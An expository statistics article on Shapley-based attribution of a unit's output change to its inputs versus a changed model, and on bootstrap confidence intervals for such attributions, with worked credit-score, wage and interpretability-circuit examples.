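# Bootstrap confidence intervals for feature and mechanism attributions learned from data

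## How a change in an output is divided between the inputs and the mechanism

Attribution splits a change in a quantity into shares and assigns each share to a cause. Economists use it to study wage gaps between groups, and machine-learning engineers use it to study changes in a model's predictions. For example, a bank might give an applicant a low credit score one year and a high score the next, after the applicant has become richer and the bank has replaced its scoring model. Attribution determines how much of the rise comes from the change in the applicant and how much from the new model.

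The case comes from *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022), which points out that the usual tools for explaining predictions cannot handle it. Tools such as SHAP and LIME score the inputs behind a single prediction and treat the model as fixed. They can attribute part of a change in score to a change in income, but not to a change in the model.

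The unit is the single case to be explained, here the applicant. The mechanism is the function that turns the inputs (income, payment history and so on) into the output, here the scoring model. The background and the foreground are the two situations being compared, often an earlier and a later date. The background output is f⁽¹⁾(x⁽¹⁾), the old mechanism applied to the old inputs, and the foreground output is f⁽²⁾(x⁽²⁾). The task is to divide the difference between these two outputs among the inputs and the mechanism.

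Budhathoki and colleagues assume that the mechanism is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always yield the same output. An appendix extends the method to noisy mechanisms, which require a causal graph of the variables. They treat inputs as causes only in the sense that the mechanism uses them to compute the output. Income causes the score because the algorithm uses income to compute it. Whether richer people actually repay their loans more often is irrelevant to why the score changed.

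### The two orders of replacement

Suppose the score depends on income in thousands and the number of missed payments. The old mechanism starts at 400, adds 3 points per thousand of income and subtracts 20 per missed payment. The new mechanism also starts at 400, but adds 4 points per thousand and subtracts 30 per missed payment. The applicant's income has risen from 40 to 50, and missed payments have fallen from 3 to 1. Pairing each mechanism with each set of inputs gives four possible outputs.

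| | Old inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old mechanism | 460 | 530 |
| New mechanism | 470 | 570 |

The score rose by 110 points, from 460 to 570. The other two numbers in the table are counterfactual scores, which the bank never issued but anyone with both mechanisms can compute. The new mechanism on the old inputs, f⁽²⁾(x⁽¹⁾), gives 470, the score the applicant would have received if only the bank's mechanism had changed. The old mechanism on the new inputs, f⁽¹⁾(x⁽²⁾), gives 530, the score if only the applicant's inputs had changed.

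There are two routes from 460 to 570. Replace the mechanism first, and it contributes 10 points, which leaves 100 for the inputs. Replace the inputs first, and they contribute 70, which leaves 40 for the mechanism. Same facts, different shares. To escape the choice, Budhathoki and colleagues borrow the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. A cause's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the causes can switch from background to foreground. With only two causes there are only two orders, and the attributions are

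π(f) = ½[f⁽²⁾(x⁽¹⁾) − f⁽¹⁾(x⁽¹⁾)] + ½[f⁽²⁾(x⁽²⁾) − f⁽¹⁾(x⁽²⁾)]

π(x) = ½[f⁽¹⁾(x⁽²⁾) − f⁽¹⁾(x⁽¹⁾)] + ½[f⁽²⁾(x⁽²⁾) − f⁽²⁾(x⁽¹⁾)]

for the mechanism and the inputs respectively. In the example the mechanism gets (10 + 40)/2 = 25 points and the inputs get (100 + 70)/2 = 85. Nothing in the two formulas depends on what kind of function the mechanism is, and the whole calculation takes four evaluations however many inputs there are.

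Changing only the mechanism adds 10 points, and changing only the inputs adds 70. The remaining 30 points of the 110-point increase appear only when both change, because the applicant's improvements count for more under the new mechanism. The Shapley value averages over the two orders of change, which assigns 15 of these 30 points to the mechanism and 15 to the inputs. If the changes have a natural order, for example because the bank replaced its model in March and the applicant's salary rose in June, Budhathoki and colleagues accept that one may follow that order instead of averaging.

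### Linear mechanisms

When both mechanisms are weighted sums of the inputs, with coefficients βⱼ, the attributions take a simple closed form:

π(xⱼ) = ½(βⱼ⁽¹⁾ + βⱼ⁽²⁾) · (xⱼ⁽²⁾ − xⱼ⁽¹⁾)

π(f) = Σⱼ ½(xⱼ⁽¹⁾ + xⱼ⁽²⁾) · (βⱼ⁽²⁾ − βⱼ⁽¹⁾)

Each input's share is its change times the average of its old and new coefficients. The mechanism's share is the change in each coefficient times the average of the old and new input, summed over the inputs. For the applicant, the rise in income contributes 3.5 × 10 = 35 points and the drop in missed payments contributes −25 × −2 = 50, for a total of 85 points from the inputs. The mechanism's 25 points are the sum of 1 × 45 = 45 from the larger coefficient on income and −10 × 2 = −20 from the more negative coefficient on missed payments. Shares can be negative, as that last term is, and a total near zero may be the sum of large terms of opposite sign.

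The published formula omits the intercept, the constant from which a score starts. This makes no difference in the example above, where both mechanisms start at 400. If the new mechanism started at 420, the score would rise by 130 points, but the slopes would still account for only 110. In a linear split of this kind, the change in intercept belongs to the mechanism, as Koh (2026) explains in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*. DoWhy, an open-source Python library for causal analysis, implements the method with one routine for linear mechanisms and another for all others. The linear routine uses only the slopes, so it would omit the 20 points from the mechanism's share, while the general routine uses each mechanism's full prediction and includes them. Users of the formula can include the intercept by adding an input that always equals one,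 with the intercept as its coefficient.

### Every input as a separate cause

For non-linear mechanisms the inputs' joint share does not fall apart so neatly, because the effect of one input may depend on the values of the others. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore offer a second, fine-grained method. It treats the mechanism and each of the d inputs as separate causes, d + 1 in all, and averages over every order of replacing them. The attribution to a cause w is

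φ(w) = Σ_A C(w | A) / [(d + 1) · (d choose |A|)]

Here A runs over all sets of other causes that might already have switched to their foreground values, and C(w | A) is the change in output when w switches next. The reciprocal of the divisor is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the causes in A come before w.

The exact calculation requires more computation as the number of causes grows, because d other causes form 2^d sets, about a million for 20 inputs and about a billion for 30. Budhathoki and colleagues report that it finishes within minutes for up to 30 inputs. For more inputs, they average over a random sample of the sets, which introduces Monte Carlo error, the approximation error due to random sampling within the computation.

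The coarse method, which bundles the inputs together, and the fine-grained method, which treats them as separate causes, agree exactly for linear mechanisms. In general they do not, even about the mechanism's share. Suppose the old mechanism adds two inputs, the new one multiplies them, and the inputs go from (1, 1) to (3, 2), so the output rises from 2 to 6. The coarse method attributes 0 to the mechanism and 4 to the inputs. The fine-grained method attributes −1/3 to the mechanism, 8/3 to the first input and 5/3 to the second. The mechanism's share differs because the fine-grained method also compares the two mechanisms at mixed points such as (3, 1), where only one input has changed.

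Koh avoids this shift with the Owen value, a two-stage variant of the Shapley value. The first stage divides the change between the mechanism and the inputs, treated as one block. The second divides the block's share among the individual inputs. In the small example, the mechanism's share stays at 0 and the inputs get 2.5 and 1.5. Anyone who reports a "mechanism share" for a non-linear model should therefore say how the causes were grouped.

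### Dummy and completeness

Budhathoki and colleagues require two properties of any such method and prove that both of their methods have them. The dummy property requires that a cause that did not change gets an attribution of zero. For example, if a person's education is the same in both years, education cannot explain why that person's wage rose. The mechanism counts as unchanged only if the old and new functions agree on every possible input, not just on this unit's. The property holds because replacing a cause with an identical copy never changes the output, so the cause's contribution is zero in every order of replacement, and so is the average.

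Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the whole change in the output. In any single order, the contributions are successive steps from the background output to the foreground output, so they sum to the difference between the two. Averaging each contribution over orders keeps this sum the same.

A cause can change and still receive zero attribution, so the converse of the dummy property does not hold. Suppose the old mechanism returns its input unchanged, the new one flips the input's sign, and the input changes from +1 to −1. The output is 1 both before and after. If the mechanism changes first, it contributes −2 and the input then contributes +2. If the input changes first, it contributes −2 and the mechanism then contributes +2. Each cause's average contribution is zero, although both changed. Budhathoki and colleagues call such cases contrived, which is fair for exact zeros,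 but partial cancellation can occur in cases that are not contrived.

Yearly attributions also do not, as a rule, sum to the attribution for the whole period. Suppose the output is a coefficient times a single input, and that at three successive dates the coefficient is 1, 1 and 2 while the input is 0, 2 and 0. Attributing each step separately gives the mechanism 0 for the first step and 1 for the second, a total of 1. Attributing the change from the first date to the last gives the mechanism 0, because the input is 0 at both dates and its intermediate value of 2 is not used.

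### The older method for group means

Social scientists had been making the same kind of split for decades, but for groups rather than single units. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa showed how to divide the difference between two populations' rates, such as their death rates, into a part due to composition (one population is older) and a part due to the specific rates (people of the same age die more often in one population). In 1973 the economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca, who did not know of Kitagawa's work, published similar splits of wage gaps based on linear regression. The method is now often called the Kitagawa-Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition.

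Kitagawa's decomposition is closely related to the linear formula above. Kitagawa multiplied the difference in each category's population share by the average of the two groups' rates, and the difference in rates by the average of the two shares. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that the regression version with averaged coefficients exactly reproduces Kitagawa's numbers when the outcome is binary, the explanatory variables are categories and the analyst fits a linear model by least squares. Koh shows that, for linear mechanisms, the two-cause Shapley split of a difference in group means is the Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition with midpoint coefficients. When the same people appear in both years, averaging the linear attributions over all of them also gives that decomposition.

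The order of replacement, which economists call the index number problem, is also the longest-debated issue in the older literature. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the choice of order can reverse a conclusion, using deaths among men and women in intensive care. In one subset of patients, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher. With the regression for women, differences in the patients' condition at admission accounted for +2.1 points of that gap (standard error 0.7). With the regression for men, they accounted for −0.7 points (standard error 1.1), which is not distinguishable from zero. Only the first result would give a doctor reason to investigate what makes men sicker on arrival.

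At least one component changed sign in 27 of 139 subsets of the data when the analysts used linear regression, and in 76 when they used TabPFN, a pretrained transformer. These reversals were significant at the 5% level in only 2 and 19 subsets, respectively. But Quintero and colleagues also prove that reversals can occur with unlimited data, so larger samples will not always remove them. They object to Shapley averaging because it hides the disagreement, as when +2.1 and −0.7 are averaged to +0.7. They advise analysts to report the results from both orders. For a single unit, this requires no extra outputs, since the four used to compute the coarse Shapley value already contain both results.

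Another option is to report the interaction as a third component, as Kitagawa did in a second version of the method. In *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021), the economist Martin Biewen argues for this on the grounds that the interaction is a joint effect that belongs to neither cause. Instant coffee needs both powder and water, so it makes little sense to credit the cup to whichever was added last. Reported this way, the applicant's 110 points become 70 for the inputs, 10 for the mechanism and 30 for the two together. The drawback is that many readers will not know what to do with the 30 points. The Shapley value removes the third component by splitting it evenly between the inputs and the mechanism, but the even split is a convention that cannot be verified from the data.

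### Sampling error and the bootstrap

A bank can look up its own scoring model, but an economist who wants to explain a change in someone's wage has to estimate the mechanism from a survey. Another survey of the same population would have reached different people and so produced different coefficients and attributions. Sampling error is the error that arises because the data are a finite sample. Budhathoki and colleagues suggest expressing it through bootstrap confidence intervals, obtained by refitting the mechanism on random subsets of the data. The bootstrap is a general method and is easiest to follow with a much simpler statistic than an attribution.

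*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) uses data from a student who suspected that basic cable channels carry more commercials than the extended channels that cost extra. Ten half-hours of each averaged 9.21 and 6.87 minutes of commercials, a difference of 2.34 minutes. The student had only one data set, but in principle one could see how far such an estimate tends to be from the true difference over all programming by collecting thousands of data sets, computing the difference in each and looking at the spread. The standard deviation of an estimate over repeated data sets is its standard error.

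*Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) solves this by using the data in place of the population. Each of the n observations has probability 1/n. One draws n of them at random with replacement, recomputes the statistic on this bootstrap sample, and repeats the process many times. Replacement is essential because drawing all n observations without it would return the original data. With replacement, some observations appear two or three times and about a third are missing, so each bootstrap sample is a slightly different data set. When the data consist of two separate samples, as here, one draws from each independently.

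Hesterberg did this 10,000 times for the commercials. The standard deviation of the 10,000 differences, 0.76 minutes, estimates the standard error. Cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5% leaves the 95% percentile interval, which runs from 0.87 to 3.84 minutes. The interval excludes zero, so the student's suspicion looks correct.

The 10,000 differences cluster around the student's estimate, 2.34, rather than the unknown true value. Resampling can therefore indicate how much an estimate would vary, but it cannot improve the estimate. More draws reduce the Monte Carlo error but not the sampling error, because they add no information about the population. Hesterberg considers 1,000 draws adequate for rough work and recommends 10,000 or more where accuracy matters.

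Statisticians judge an interval by its coverage, which is how often intervals built in the same way from repeated data sets contain the true value. A 95% interval should contain it 95% of the time. Coverage is a property of the procedure, since any single interval either contains the true value or misses it. Nobody can tell which from the interval alone, so researchers usually measure coverage in simulations where they set the true value.

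Percentile intervals often fall short of their nominal coverage in small samples. A sample tends to be slightly less spread out than its population, and the percentile interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the spread. For the mean of normally distributed data, Hesterberg's figures imply that a nominal 95% interval with these two faults covers the true mean about 85% of the time with 5 observations, 90% with 10 and 94% with 80. Coverage is worse for skewed data, because a correct interval should extend much further toward the long tail and the percentile interval makes only about a third of that correction.

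Bias shifts the percentile interval in the wrong direction. Suppose an estimator is too high on average by a fifth of a standard error. A correct 90% interval should then extend from 1.84 standard errors below the estimate to 1.44 above it. But applying the same estimator to the bootstrap samples adds the bias a second time, so the percentile interval extends from 1.44 below to 1.84 above.

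## When the mechanism is known: scores without estimation error

Suppose the applicant whose score rose by 110 points asks the bank why. The bank has both scoring models on file, so it can calculate that 85 points are due to the applicant's inputs and 25 to the new model. Nothing in this calculation is estimated, so anyone who repeats it gets the same two numbers, and there is no unknown true value for a 95% interval around the 25 to contain.

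The bank probably estimated the new model's coefficients from past loans, and different loans would have led to different coefficients. If it refitted the model on random subsets of those loans, it might find that the mechanism's share ranges from 15 to 35 points. This range describes models the bank might have deployed, which may interest the people who validate its models. But none of the refitted models scored this applicant, so giving the applicant the range would suggest doubt about how the score came about when there is none.

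Budhathoki and colleagues treat a given mechanism the same way. They define the output as whatever the algorithm produces, even if it differs from the real-world quantity the algorithm is meant to predict. They write that if we believe the mechanisms have no uncertainty, "e.g., among models in a class", their methods return "point estimates with zero uncertainties".

Zero uncertainty requires access to the mechanism. A bank that uses a linear scoring rule knows which linear rule it used, so it has no uncertainty among the models in that class. An economist who fits a linear wage equation to a survey may feel just as sure of the coefficients, but that confidence does not make them exact. Even someone who knew the best linear equation could be wrong that wages follow a linear equation at all. A practical test for uncertainty is whether a fresh sample of data would change the thing to be explained,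 which it would not if that thing is a deployed model.

### True to the model or true to the data

The same fitted model can be the thing we want to understand or a tool for learning about the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) develops this distinction for explanations of single predictions. These explanations compare a prediction with the average prediction, and computing their Shapley values requires an output for cases where only some of the inputs are known. The interventional approach fills in the missing inputs without regard to the known ones, while the observational approach uses values typical of people who share the known ones.

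For a linear model, the interventional share of input j is βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), the coefficient times the input's difference from its average, so an input that the model does not use gets zero. The observational approach can give credit to an unused input if it is correlated with a used one. Chen and colleagues show this with a model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using data on 25,535 Americans. Body mass index, which was not in the model, received no interventional credit but some observational credit.

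The better approach depends on what the user wants to know. In a test with data from a lending site, Chen and colleagues reset up to ten of each applicant's inputs to their average values, starting with those that the explanation ranked highest. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the observational ranking placed some inputs that barely affected the model near the top. For an applicant who wants to lower the predicted risk, the explanation should therefore be true to the model.

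Their second test used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The researchers fitted a Lasso, a regression that keeps a few inputs and drops the rest. Here the observational ranking found more of the 40 genes, since the Lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop others that matter. A biologist wants to learn about the genes rather than this particular Lasso, which would have been different with other patients. Attributions meant to be true to the data therefore need an interval that accounts for error in estimating the model, for instance one obtained by refitting it. In *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish model-based from system-based explanations, and warn that small errors in system-based explanations can lead to false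 discoveries.

However, observational attributions have sampling error even when the model is known, because they depend on correlations that the analyst must estimate. One of Chen and colleagues' examples is the known model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃. Suppose its inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and only x₂ and x₃ are correlated, with correlation ρ. For a unit whose inputs all equal 1, the observational shares are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. If ρ is 0.5 and the analyst estimates it from 100 people, the standard error is about 0.075 for the correlation and about 0.04 for the second share, which is 2.25. The interventional shares are 1, 2 and 3 whatever the correlation.

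Researchers still disagree about which approach should be the default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts that Dominik Janzing, a co-author of the unit-level method, and two colleagues argued for the interventional approach in almost all uses. Kjersti Aas and two colleagues objected that it evaluates the model at combinations of inputs that never occur. The fine-grained unit-level method is open to the same objection, since it mixes a person's old and new inputs, but the outputs at those mixed points are at least exact when the mechanism is known.

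### Monte Carlo error from sampled orders

With many inputs, analysts average a cause's contribution over a random sample of orders. If the contribution has standard deviation s across all orders, its average over M random orders has Monte Carlo standard error s/√M. The estimate is unbiased, as Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) note in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, but halving its error takes four times as many orders.

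The applicant's rise in income contributes 30 points if it comes before the change of model and 40 if it comes after. Each happens in half of all orders, so the exact share is 35 points and the standard deviation across orders, s, is 5. With 100 random orders the standard error is 0.5 points, and with 10,000 it is 0.05.

Budhathoki and colleagues checked this on linear mechanisms with 10, 20 and 30 inputs, for which the closed formula gives the exact answer. Over 100 randomly generated mechanisms, the mean absolute error fell as they sampled more orders. They conclude that users with many inputs can trade accuracy for speed.

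Linear mechanisms are an easy test, though, because each input's contribution, like income's, takes only two values, however many other inputs there are. If each sampled order is paired with its reverse, income switches before the model in one and after it in the other, so its contribution averages exactly 35 over the pair. The mechanism's share is also exact, so a single order and its reverse would have been enough for all 30 inputs. Mitchell and colleagues include such reversed pairs among their methods for reducing Monte Carlo error. For non-linear mechanisms, the errors cancel only partly. In the earlier example, where a sum of two inputs became a product, reversed pairs cut the standard error of the mechanism's share by about 30% for the same number of orders.

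Users who only need to know which inputs matter most can use the results so far to decide when to stop sampling. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, keep sampling until a test confirms the top K inputs at a chosen error rate. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every batch would produce too many false positives, so one of their two algorithms uses a sequential test, which is designed to be repeated.

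The standard deviation s of a feature's contributions across orders is easily confused with s/√M, the standard error of their average over M sampled orders. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2020) explains a model's prediction that a two-year-old boy in second class would survive the sinking of the Titanic. Travelling in second class lowers the predicted chance of survival by about 7 percentage points in one order and raises it by 48 in another. The paper calls the interquartile range of such contributions "explanation level uncertainty". Sampling more orders does not shrink this range, because it reflects an interaction between age and class inside a fixed model. The average over all orders is still a single exact number.

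DoWhy can produce intervals that reflect only Monte Carlo error by repeating the random sampling without refitting anything. These intervals are sound for a known mechanism but too narrow for a learned one.

### The choice of reference data

The unit-level method compares a person with the same person at an earlier date, so the reference is part of the question. Most tools for explaining a single prediction instead compare the person with a set of other people, and the scores depend on which people are in the set. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a hypothetical removal company whose model recommends every man and ignores lifting ability. Nine in ten applicants are men. For a man who lifts well, being male gets 0.1 of the score if the reference is the pool of applicants and 0.5 if the reference treats men and women as equally common. With the observational approach,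 being male gets 0.05 and lifting ability gets another 0.05. These values are all exact answers to different questions, so an interval around one should not be widened to include the others.

Once the analyst has chosen a reference population, the tool usually uses a random sample of it, which adds sampling error that a confidence interval can quantify. Merrick and Taly show that the attribution is the average of the attributions against each single reference, so a 95% interval is that average ± 1.96 × SD/√N, where SD is the standard deviation of the single-reference attributions and N is the number of references. The formula needs no additional Shapley calculations, whereas the bootstrap might. When they applied it to a model of hourly bike rentals with 100 references, the hour of day had an attribution of −10 rentals and an interval from −36 to 15, so its sign was unclear. With the full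 test set, the interval ran from 0.0 to 5.1.

An average attribution can have a narrow interval even when the individual attributions vary widely. The hour's average attribution was only about 3 rentals because large positive and negative values cancelled out, yet the hour had the largest absolute attribution of any input against more than 60% of the single references.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that sampled references can change the reasons an applicant is given. They ran the same explanation procedure twice on one rejected loan applicant, with the same trained model. The first run gave credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the main reasons, and the second gave savings, checking account and credit history. In a data set of 45,000 borrowers, with 100 reference rows per run and a neural network as the model, the top-ranked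 input differed in 43% of the comparisons between runs. The attributions moved little, which suggests that inputs of nearly equal importance were swapping ranks. These swaps still matter if the letter to the applicant lists only three reasons.

Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models with new random seeds while keeping the explanation settings fixed. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explanation did in the two smaller data sets, with 392 and 988 people, but less in the two with about 45,000 people. A larger training set thus does not make explanations stable if the reference sample stays at 100 rows. Replacing the random rows with a few cluster averages made the results much more repeatable, but often moved them away from those based on the full data.

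### Averages over a sample of units

The bank might also want to know how much its new model changed scores on average. If it averages the mechanism's share over all its customers, the result is as exact as the single applicant's 25 points. If it averages over 400 customers chosen at random from a much larger number, and the share has a standard deviation of 20 points between customers, the average has a standard error of 20/√400 = 1 point. Because the models are known, this error comes only from leaving customers out of the sample.

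In their study of American earnings, Budhathoki and colleagues averaged over 595 heads of household and attributed 76% of the growth in average log earnings between 1976 and 1982 to the mechanism and 24% to the inputs. They say that they explain the gap with respect to the prediction model, and the percentages are exact for these people and the two fitted regressions. As estimates for American households, the percentages are subject to error from both the choice of people and the regressions. An interval that held the regressions fixed would capture only the error from the choice of people.

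Such an interval is still useful if it is labelled correctly. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) summarise a trained model by fitting a simple linear equation to its predictions, and report confidence intervals for the coefficients. They resample the units and refit the linear summary, but do not refit the model. They state that the results describe the trained model's behaviour and not the process that generated the data.

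### Circuits in a fixed neural network

Research on the inner workings of language models is an extreme case, because every weight is known and the explanations still vary. A circuit is a small set of the network's connections thought to carry out a task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. To score a connection, researchers run the network on a prompt, replace the connection's signal with the one from an altered prompt, and measure how much the output changes. They average the scores over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest averages.

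Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that this procedure estimates a population quantity, the expected score over all prompts for the task. The score is exact for one pair of prompts, but it varies across pairs. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the standard deviation of the exact scores was often about half their mean. For the faster approximations in common use, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

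Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and searched for a circuit in each, leaving the network unchanged. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.56. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The overlap was higher, 0.79, when they generated new sets of prompts instead. New data sets measure sampling error more directly, so the bootstrap may have exaggerated that error here. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average bootstrap overlap exceeds 0.8.

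Some of this variation comes from the scoring method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduced a score that follows each signal more closely as the prompt changes. The resulting circuits overlapped between samples of prompts at least as much as before, and often more. But better scoring did not remove the effect of wording. In GPT-2 small, sentence templates for the verb task fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common. An average over both groups may be precise without describing either one.

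*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the search can return structurally different circuits that implement the same computation. Measuring only the overlap between connections can therefore overstate how much two explanations disagree, so a stability check should also compare what the circuits do.

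## When the mechanism is learned: refitting it on random subsets of the data

An economist who estimates a wage equation from each of two surveys cannot treat the resulting attributions as exact. Budhathoki and colleagues write that "uncertainties are inherent" once we learn the mechanisms from data. In a single sentence, they propose refitting the mechanisms on random subsets of the data.

That sentence leaves the user to decide how large the subsets should be and what should stay fixed from one to the next.

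### The procedure

The analyst first fits both mechanisms to all the data and computes the attributions, which serve as the point estimates. To get the intervals, the analyst repeatedly refits the mechanisms on random subsets of the data and recomputes the attributions.

1. Draw a random sample of the background data and a random sample of the foreground data.
2. Refit the background mechanism on the first sample and the foreground mechanism on the second.
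3. Apply the two refitted mechanisms to the explained unit's own inputs, x⁽¹⁾ and x⁽²⁾, which are the same in every round.
4. Compute the attributions to the mechanism and to every input, and store them together as one set.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4, typically 1,000 times or more.
6. For each cause, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of its scores as the ends of the 95% interval.

The unit's inputs stay fixed because the question is about this person, whose income and education are known, and only the mechanisms are uncertain.

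Each round should repeat everything the analyst did to obtain the original mechanisms. If cross-validation determined the depth of a decision tree, for instance, each refit should choose the depth again, because another sample might have led to another choice. Many learners are also random. The DoWhy library's user guide *Estimating Confidence Intervals* mentions that AutoGluon, a tool that builds prediction models automatically, gives two different models when trained twice on the same data. Using a new random seed in each round includes this variation in the interval. If the attributions come from a random sample of orders, each round also adds Monte Carlo error, which widens the interval unless the analyst samples enough orders.

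"Random subsets" could mean bootstrap samples, which contain repeats, or smaller samples drawn without replacement. Repeats are a problem for learners that use cross-validation, which tests a model on data kept out of its training. If a person appears twice, one copy can land in the training data and the other in the test data, and a model that has memorised the first copy will look accurate. *Cheap Subsampling bootstrap confidence intervals for fast and robust inference* (2025) proposes drawing without replacement, partly for this reason and partly to save computing time. But a mechanism fitted to fewer people varies more, so the interval needs a correction for subset size.

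In the lecture slides *Bootstrap methods* (2022), the economist A. Colin Cameron uses 999 rounds for confidence intervals and warns that software defaults are often too low.

The person being explained is often in the data, and some bootstrap samples will leave that person out. This usually has little effect on a linear regression fitted to several hundred people. But a very flexible learner may reproduce the person's wage when the sample includes them and predict something quite different when it doesn't, which widens their interval.

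### A linear example

Suppose a mechanism with two inputs and no intercept has coefficients (2, 1) in the background and (3, 1) in the foreground, and a unit's inputs go from (4, 10) to (6, 10). The output rises by 10, from 18 to 28. The linear formulas give the first input 2.5 × 2 = 5 and the second input 0, because it did not change. They give the mechanism 1 × 5 + 0 × 10 = 5.

Now suppose the four coefficients are estimates, each with a standard error of 0.2. Three rounds of refitting might look like this:

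| Data used | Old coefficients | New coefficients | First input | Second input | Mechanism | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | (2.0, 1.0) | (3.0, 1.0) | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Refit 1 | (2.1, 0.9) | (2.9, 1.2) | 5.0 | 0 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Refit 2 | (1.8, 1.1) | (3.1, 0.8) | 4.9 | 0 | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Refit 3 | (2.2, 1.2) | (3.0, 0.7) | 5.2 | 0 | −1.0 | 4.2 |

The first input's score barely moves, while the mechanism's score ranges from −1 to 7. If the errors in the four coefficients are independent, the variances of the scores are

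Var π(xⱼ) = ¼ (xⱼ⁽²⁾ − xⱼ⁽¹⁾)² · [Var βⱼ⁽¹⁾ + Var βⱼ⁽²⁾]

Var π(f) = Σⱼ ¼ (xⱼ⁽¹⁾ + xⱼ⁽²⁾)² · [Var βⱼ⁽¹⁾ + Var βⱼ⁽²⁾]

An input's score multiplies the errors in its coefficients by the change in the input, while the mechanism's score multiplies them by the input's average level, which is often much larger. Each coefficient here has a variance of 0.2² = 0.04, so the sum in square brackets is 0.08. The first input's score has variance 1 × 0.08 and a standard error of 0.28, and the second input's score has a standard error of zero. The mechanism's score has variance 25 × 0.08 + 100 × 0.08 = 10 and a standard error of 3.16.

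The point estimate is 5 for both the first input and the mechanism. With normally distributed errors, the 95% interval runs from 4.4 to 5.6 for the input and from −1.2 to 11.2 for the mechanism. The data therefore let us estimate the input's contribution fairly precisely, but the mechanism could account for all of the rise or none of it. Four fifths of the variance of the mechanism's estimate comes from the second input, even though neither that input nor its estimated coefficient changed.

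For linear mechanisms, the mechanism's share equals the difference between the two equations' predictions for a unit halfway between the old and new inputs, here (5, 10). The interval is therefore narrow for units that resemble many people in the data and wide for unusual ones, as intervals for predictions are.

Independent errors are a simplification. In a regression without an intercept whose inputs are all positive, a fit that overestimates one coefficient tends to underestimate another, because together they have to match the same outputs. The mechanism's variance then needs a term for every pair of inputs:

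Var π(f) = Σⱼ Σₖ x̄ⱼ x̄ₖ · Cov(βⱼ⁽²⁾ − βⱼ⁽¹⁾, βₖ⁽²⁾ − βₖ⁽¹⁾)

where x̄ⱼ is the average of the unit's old and new values of input j. If the errors of the two coefficients in each period have a correlation of −0.5, the mechanism's variance falls from 10 to 6 and its interval runs from 0.2 to 9.8, which just excludes zero. An analyst who refits the equations does not have to work out these correlations, since they are present in every set of refitted coefficients. The same loop also works for decision trees and neural networks, for which no such simple formula exists.

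### Panel data

The example also assumed that errors in the background were independent of errors in the foreground. That is reasonable if each survey sampled its respondents separately, in which case the analyst should resample each period's data separately. In a panel, the same people answer every time, so the analyst should resample people rather than rows and keep both years of each person together. A person drawn twice then contributes both years twice.

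People who earn more than an equation predicts in one year tend to do so in other years. Greene's course materials, *Econometric Analysis of Panel Data*, include wage regressions fitted to a panel of 595 Americans observed for seven years. In one of these regressions, the residuals (actual minus predicted log wages) had a correlation of 0.62 between successive rows. About one in seven pairs of successive rows joins one person's last year to the next person's first, so the correlation within the same person is probably higher.

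If such a panel happens to include unusually well-paid office workers, the estimated premium for office work will probably be too high in both years. The two errors partly cancel in the difference between the coefficients, which determines the mechanism's share, but reinforce each other in their average, which determines the inputs' shares. If the errors in each coefficient in the linear example have a correlation of 0.6 between the two periods, the mechanism's standard error falls from 3.16 to 2, and the first input's rises from 0.28 to 0.36.

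The mechanism's interval now runs from 1.1 to 8.9. Resampling the two years separately would break the link between them and give an interval from −1.2 to 11.2. An analyst who did this would wrongly conclude that the data are compatible with an unchanged mechanism. The same mistake would make the first input's interval too narrow.

Kapetanios (2008) studied resampling panels by drawing whole units, each with all its periods. This method suits data with dependence over time but not between units. If several people in the data belong to the same household, for example, drawing whole households would be safer.

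### Zeros and sums after refitting

The dummy property still holds for inputs. An input that did not change gets exactly zero in every refit, whatever the learner, so its interval starts and ends at zero. This follows from the arithmetic, though readers could mistake it for a very precise finding about the input. The input's coefficient may still be highly uncertain, and that uncertainty widens the mechanism's interval instead, as with the second input in the example.

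The property is of little use for the mechanism after estimation, because two fits to different data almost never coincide, even if the process that produced the data did not change. Suppose the true coefficients in the example were (2, 1) in both periods. The output would rise by 4, all of it due to the first input. With independent errors, the estimated share of the mechanism would still have a standard error of 3.16, so it would typically be about 2.5 points above or below zero. Without an interval, an analyst could easily mistake this estimation error for a real change in the mechanism.

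Analysts with good reason to think the mechanism stayed the same can fit a single equation to both periods. If they supply only one mechanism, DoWhy divides the whole change among the inputs. In the example, this removes the spurious mechanism share and leaves the first input's standard error at about 0.28.

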